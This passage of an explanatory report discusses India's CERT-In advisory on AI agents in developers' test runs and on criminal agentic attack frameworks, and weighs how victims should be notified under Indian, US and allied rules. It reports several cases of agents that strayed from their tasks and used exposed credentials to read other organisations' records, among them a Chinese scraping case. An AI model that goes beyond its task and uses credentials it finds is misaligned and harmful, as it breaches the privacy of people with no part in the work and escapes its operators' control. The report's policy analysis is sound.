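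In its own advisory, CERT-In asks developers to notify both the affected organisation and CERT-In, which would fill this gap if they complied. A company that followed both documents would tell the victim and both governments. But the documents are voluntary, and neither government has said what happens if a company ignores them.

The US administration seems unlikely to make such notice compulsory. President Donald Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Some members of Congress want to go further, and Johnson links to a report on a bill that would create a federal body to investigate AI-driven hacks. Australia is closer to a binding rule, because its government has accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory reporting. However, an Australian law would not necessarily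 help a victim in India.

### The complaint that victims come last

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article on the technology site TechRadar, Parnes (2026) says the American practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells detection and incident response for cloud systems, and so has a commercial interest in organisations feeling they need more protection.

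The complaint is still largely fair. Only one of the ten practices is specifically about affected parties, and it depends on the developer having noticed the incident. An organisation that finds an unexplained login needs to know how to recognise an agent, whom to ask and what evidence the developer should provide. A document for developers cannot settle all of this, but it could at least say how quickly they should give notice. The headings of the reporting practices contain no deadline.

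In the agencies' defence, preventing an intrusion protects the victim better than any notice afterwards. The Indian organisations would have benefited more if the agent had been unable to use their credentials than if they had been told promptly that it had used them.

NIST is planning more work, and began doing so before the summer's incidents. More than 400 participants from government, industry and universities attended a workshop on 14 May, and NIST published the findings at the start of November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work that includes new resources to prepare model developers for incidents, better information sharing and an update of the agency's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents. NIST also wants to clarify the responsibilities of "model developers, deployers, and users". Work organised around those three groups could easily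 overlook the Indian organisations again, because they had not built, installed or used the agents that read their records.

### CISA's alert on criminals' agents

Six weeks after CERT-In reported the criminal campaign, the American agency CISA described the same kind of attack. Its 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), names five tools that attackers have used to speed up and expand their intrusions: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure.

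Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. Greig also mentions recent cyber incidents at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture. The alert does not name any of them, so it is not evidence that AI was involved in those incidents.

*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) is about agents doing what their operators want. Its headline could apply equally to an agent that had strayed from a test, and a reader who had followed the Indian story might easily take it that way.

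CISA's analysis agrees closely with the one CERT-In published in October, before CISA's alert. Both agencies say the frameworks let attackers reach more organisations and try more routes into each, while the methods they use and the weaknesses they exploit stay the same. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre came to a similar view in "Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster", an alert that CISA recommends. The American and British alerts are good independent support for what the Indian advisory says about criminals, but they do not confirm what it says about test runs.

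The call for faster containment amounts to one recommendation, that organisations designate people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. Suppose a night-shift analyst at a hospital sees an intruder moving between servers. Disconnecting the booking system would stop the intruder but also stop the bookings, so the analyst calls a manager, who calls the head of the department. That delay might be tolerable with a human attacker, but an attack by agents may take only a few hours, and the hospital could lose much of that time waiting for approval. If managers have already approved the disconnection and staff have tested it, the analyst can act at once.

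An analyst who is free to disconnect systems can respond faster, but will sometimes disconnect one over a false alarm. Testing beforehand shows what else stops working when a system goes offline, so managers can approve only the actions whose side effects they are willing to accept.

CISA also recommends that organisations limit what is reachable from the internet, install security updates promptly and give accounts the fewest permissions they need. It advises them to store logs on a separate, protected system and watch for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. Narrow permissions would restrict a test agent as much as they would a criminal. Watching for bursts may be less useful, since a test agent that signs in with a valid password and reads a few records may not produce one.

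### Allied guidance on installing agents

The allied governments' broadest joint document on agents predates both the Indian report and the Hugging Face breach. On 1 May CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, written with the NSA and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It gives cautious advice to organisations that introduce agents into their own systems. In the version from Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, the agencies suggest that an organisation with a repetitive task consider whether it could reduce or eliminate the work, which may be less risky than assigning it to an agent.

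According to Seth, Australia also recommends that organisations give agents only the permissions their tasks require, keep human oversight of sensitive actions, monitor agents continuously, and make sure that people can audit agents' actions and reverse them where necessary. Like Kaspersky's advice in India, these recommendations are for organisations that run their own agents. A company can restore a file that its own agent has changed, but it can't make a confidential record secret again after someone else's agent has read it.

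### CSIS's test for New Delhi and Washington

In a November piece for CSIS, Goswamy argued that the response of India and the United States is "an early test of whether they can manage frontier AI risk together". The argument rests on the fact that India can advise AI developers, but American agencies are better placed to obtain records from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which are based in the United States. American involvement in the Indian cases is likely, though CERT-In has not confirmed it.

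The two governments could start with a modest form of cooperation, sharing incident reports. If a US agency learned that an American company's agent had entered an Indian system, it could send CERT-In the report and any technical traces that would help the victim check its logs. CERT-In could send the US agency evidence that an American developer had missed. Neither step would require a new law or a treaty on AI.

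There is little public evidence of such cooperation so far. CISA's alert appeared two weeks after Goswamy's article and dealt with a threat that CERT-In had already reported. The alert, to which Canada's cyber centre contributed, pointed readers to British and Canadian alerts and to blog posts by Google and Microsoft, but not to CERT-In's advisory. The agencies behind the May guidance all come from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with long-established channels for sharing warnings, and India is not a member. CISA and CERT-In may well exchange information privately, and one list of links is weak evidence about a relationship between two governments. But CISA could easily have added the Indian advisory, which described the same kind of tools and reached much the same conclusions.

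## What India left undisclosed, and who wants more

CERT-In's advisory does not name the model providers, their models or the Indian organisations, and it gives no sectors, totals or dates. It refers to providers and organisations in the plural, which implies at least two of each.

CERT-In also did not say whether anyone has told the people whose personal data was in the records the agents read. A customer of an affected company cannot tell from the advisory whether he is one of them. The organisations themselves probably know by now, since somebody needed to ask them to replace the exposed credentials, but CERT-In has not confirmed that they do.

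Ravindran and Joshi (2026) note in *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force* that India also did not disclose what happened to the data. A provider may have deleted the transcripts, kept them as evidence or passed them to a contractor for review. Deletion would protect the customers' privacy, but it could destroy the only full record of the intrusion.

The missing dates matter for the same reason. CERT-In's 2022 directions require organisations to keep their system logs for 180 days. Anthropic found its January intrusion in August, more than 180 days later. An Indian organisation that was told that late and had kept its logs only for the minimum period would have no logs from the time of the intrusion to check the company's account against.

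### What has come out since

By early December 2026 no AI company appears to have said publicly that its agents had entered Indian systems. The Reuters story in The Straits Times included no company comment, and OpenAI's account of the Australian breach covered only Australian systems, as The Hindu pointed out in the article that Deshmukh retells. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that has said nothing publicly has nothing to report or has reported privately to CERT-In.

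As far as the public record shows, ministers have not supplied the missing details either. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, answered a question about AI and cybersecurity in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, on 30 July, but that was eleven weeks before the advisory. He warned that AI could enable "rapid vulnerability exploitation" and "credential compromise", according to ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026). He also described CERT-In's training exercises, which had drawn 1,470 participants from 345 organisations.

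Parliament does not normally sit in October, so members have had little time to ask about the advisory. Their questions matter more than usual because citizens have few other ways to get an answer. The Right to Information Act lets people request government records, but in November 2023 the government exempted CERT-In from it, except for requests about corruption or human rights violations. A member of Parliament could try to obtain the correspondence, as an Australian senator did, though a minister may decline on national security grounds.

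### What the law required in October 2026

CERT-In could probably find out much more than it has published. Section 70B of the Information Technology Act allows it to demand information from service providers, data centres, companies and "any other person". Anyone who refuses risks up to a year in prison, a fine of up to ₹1 crore (10 million rupees) or both. CERT-In could use this power to ask a developer for the transcript of an agent's run. The demand would be difficult to enforce against a company with no presence in India, but a developer that wants Indian customers has good reason to cooperate.

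The 2022 directions require companies, service providers, data centres and government bodies to report an incident within six hours of noticing it "or being brought to notice" about it. In the test-run cases, an organisation that detected nothing therefore still comes under the six-hour rule once an AI company tells it what happened.

It is less clear whether the rule also covers the AI company. CERT-In's FAQ on the directions extends them to foreign firms that serve users in India, and makes whoever notices an incident responsible for reporting it. A developer with Indian customers might therefore have six hours to report an intrusion after finding it in its transcripts. But CERT-In wrote the directions mainly for organisations whose own systems are attacked. It also called the October disclosures "voluntary", which suggests it does not think the developers were required to make them.

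None of this obliges anyone to tell the people affected. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 will, but its breach notice provisions were not yet in force in October 2026. When the government published the detailed rules in November 2025, the provisions setting up the new regulator, the Data Protection Board, applied at once. The duties of organisations that hold personal data, including breach notice, were to begin 18 months later, in May 2027.

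Under those provisions, an organisation that decides why and how it processes personal data must tell the board and every affected person about a breach "without delay". Within 72 hours of learning of the breach, it must also send the board a fuller report, with any findings about who caused it. These duties apply however small the harm. The definition of a breach includes unauthorised processing that compromises confidentiality, so an agent that only read records would very likely cause a breach. Failing to give notice can lead to a penalty of up to ₹200 crore (2 billion rupees).

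Until then, an older provision, section 43A of the Information Technology Act, allows people to claim compensation from a company that was negligent with their sensitive personal data. The section does not require the company to tell them about the breach, so they would have to find out some other way before claiming.

### One intrusion, five possible notices

Suppose a developer in California discovers on Monday 5 October 2026 that one of its agents used an exposed password in June to read the customer records of a furniture retailer in Pune. The developer spends three days checking, then reaches the retailer at 10 am on Thursday. The second column below shows the position on those dates, and the third shows what would happen if the same events took place once the breach notice provisions apply.

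| Who tells whom | October 2026 | With breach notice in force |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tells the retailer | No clear duty or deadline | No clear duty or deadline |
| Developer tells CERT-In | Unsettled; at most six hours from Monday's discovery | Unsettled |
| Retailer tells CERT-In | By 4 pm on Thursday | By 4 pm on Thursday |
| Retailer tells its customers | No general duty | Without delay |
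| Retailer tells the Data Protection Board | No duty yet | Without delay, with details by 10 am on Sunday |

The company whose agent caused the breach has the vaguest duties. The retailer has six hours to report a breach it learned about that morning, and a bank in its position would also have to inform the Reserve Bank of India within two to six hours. To write a useful report, the retailer would need the developer's transcript, which it has no obvious right to see.

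The developer might instead tell only CERT-In, as the companies may have done in the real cases. The retailer's six hours would then begin only when CERT-In or the developer told it of the breach, and CERT-In has no public deadline for doing so. Developers could avoid the problem by notifying both CERT-In and the retailer, as the advisory asks. The new data protection rules will not solve it by themselves, because customers will still depend on the retailer to inform them, and the retailer will still depend on the developer.

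### The call to name the companies

The Hindu wants CERT-In to identify the companies and developers responsible for every reported intrusion and to publish the details. It also wants the information technology ministry to investigate and write a policy to protect Indian systems. According to Deshmukh, the newspaper worries that the providers may have sent private emails to a single agency, as OpenAI first did in Australia. The public, and perhaps the victims, would then have no way of knowing that an agent had reached them.

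Private notice would address part of this worry better than publicity would. If CERT-In announced which company's agents were responsible, the furniture retailer's customers still would not know whether the agents had read their records. The retailer could tell them privately by letter.

Naming the provider would also help victims seek compensation. Under Section 43 of the Information Technology Act, anyone who enters a computer without the owner's permission is liable to compensate those affected, even without a dishonest motive. Courts have not yet tested whether an agent's login counts as the developer's own act, but a victim cannot bring a claim without knowing whose agent it was. Outsiders could also compare the Indian cases with the company's disclosures elsewhere and find out whether it had already counted the same intrusions.

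### Independent checks and mandatory reporting

Balaraman Ravindran heads the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. In September, Ravindran and Joshi called for independent checks of AI systems, tiered rules on who can access them, and mandatory incident reporting. After the advisory, they argued that if only the companies that build and run agents can record what the agents do, India depends on "corporate good faith" for both detection and disclosure. They added that relying on good faith would not be a sound security strategy even if every company disclosed every incident.

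Their best example comes from China. In early October, independent researchers uncovered and traced a group of agents that had made more than 2,600 attempts to scrape data from Amap, Alibaba's mapping service. The agents were reportedly part of an evaluation team's tests on Tencent Cloud, and they sometimes used credentials from a public code repository, much as the agents in India did. The case is also a reason not to assume that every provider that wrote to CERT-In was American.

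The three proposals would help the organisations in the test-run cases to different degrees. Mandatory reporting would cover a company that finds an intrusion and keeps quiet, but not one that never looks. Independent checks could cover both, provided the checkers can search the transcripts themselves. Access rules would probably help least, since the developers in these cases were running their own models. Such rules could make it harder for criminals to obtain a powerful commercial model, but the campaign that CERT-In found relied on frameworks anyone can download.

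Ravindran and Joshi are encouraged that CERT-In detected the criminal campaign on its own, but note that it did not detect the test agents that way. More threat hunting may not change this, because an agent that only reads a few records leaves analysts little to find. An independent investigator would do better to look at the developer's transcripts.

The discussion paper *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) considered a reporting system a year before the advisory. The government's AI guidelines propose a database of incidents but, as DT Next's *A roadmap to balance AI progress with accountability* points out, do not mention a dedicated authority with the power to investigate them. The guidelines suggest that CERT-In or the regulators of particular industries could oversee compliance. Experts quoted by DT Next fear confusion over who is in charge, which the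 test-run cases make plausible. An agent that reads a bank's customer records could concern CERT-In, the Reserve Bank and, from 2027, the Data Protection Board. None of them specialises in why an AI model strayed from its task.

*Governing AI Agents*, also from the Madras centre, takes a softer approach. It recommends that leading developers and major users of agents make voluntary commitments, with independent verification and certification. The verification is the valuable part, because CERT-In has not said that anyone outside the companies checked whether their disclosures were complete. The paper also calls for technical standards for identifying agents and tracing their actions. These would help a victim find out whose agent had accessed its systems, provided the agent still carried its identification after straying from its task.

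Tewari, an opposition member of parliament, also wants binding rules, but ones that apply at an earlier stage. In the column, Tewari argues that India has concentrated on AI-generated content, which covers "only a fraction" of the risk, and calls for security and resilience requirements for agents that escape control, including measures to reduce the likelihood and impact of an incident. Making CERT-In's advice on isolating test runs compulsory would be one such measure. India would struggle to inspect a test run in another country, but it could make compliance a condition of selling AI services to Indian customers. Tewari can also ask the minister directly for the facts that CERT-In withheld.

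### What potential victims can do themselves

Security specialists emphasise organisations' own defences. The argument for this is based on CERT-In's finding that the weaknesses were conventional, or "old and well-known", as Hindustan Times put it. A company can cancel an exposed key immediately, without waiting for a law, a foreign developer or an answer in parliament.

That is a good argument for acting now, but it doesn't justify withholding the details. Ganesh Iyer of Trellix advised businesses in Business Standard to demand proof that a security product works. The best test is against real cases, and CERT-In apparently has several. It could publish how often the agents signed in, how much they read and how quickly they moved, without naming any organisation.

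Better security would also leave open the question of who is responsible. From May 2027, an Indian company that fails to take reasonable security precautions can face a penalty of up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees) under the data protection law. The developer whose agent used the company's password faces no comparably clear penalty in India. If policy consisted only of the specialists' advice, most of the cost would fall on organisations that neither built the agents nor authorised their access, and small firms would find it hardest to bear.

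### The case for confidentiality

No Indian official appears to have explained the secrecy in public, but it can reasonably be defended. If CERT-In named a developer that had searched its own records and reported an intrusion, while a competitor that had never searched stayed out of the news, other developers' lawyers might well conclude that not searching is safer.

The evidence so far does not strongly support this fear. OpenAI and Anthropic have put their names to accounts of serious intrusions, and OpenAI disclosed further Australian cases after the prime minister criticised it. However, OpenAI was under heavy pressure by then, and a smaller company might see how it was treated and decide to stay silent. A legal duty to report would make silence riskier, but companies would still be tempted not to look for intrusions, which is one more reason to combine the duty with independent checks.

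One possible compromise is the system used in American aviation. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, the US space agency, but the protection does not cover accidents, which the authorities investigate openly. India could likewise keep a developer's name confidential if its agent tried a password and failed, but publish the name if the agent read personal records. Under that rule, the providers in the October cases would no longer be anonymous.

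The argument for secrecy is stronger for the organisations. If an agent found a company's key in an old version of some public code, anyone who learned the company's name could search for the same key. The repeat attacks that CERT-In observed indicate how quickly criminals exploit an unfinished repair, though they are not evidence that publicity is dangerous, because those criminals already knew their targets. The danger should fall sharply once an organisation has replaced its credentials and checked its systems, so it is a better reason for delay than for permanent secrecy.

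CERT-In also has legal grounds for caution. Its 2013 operating rules generally prevent it from identifying an organisation affected by an incident without that organisation's written consent or a court order. It is less clear how far the rules protect a company that reports an intrusion by its own agent. The Hindu's demand concerns the developers, so CERT-In could partly meet it without naming a victim.

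Neither argument explains why CERT-In withheld the number of disclosures or the months when the intrusions happened. Naming a broad sector such as finance or health would seldom identify anyone, although CERT-In would have to be careful in an industry with only a few large companies. It could also say, without naming anyone, whether the affected people have been notified.
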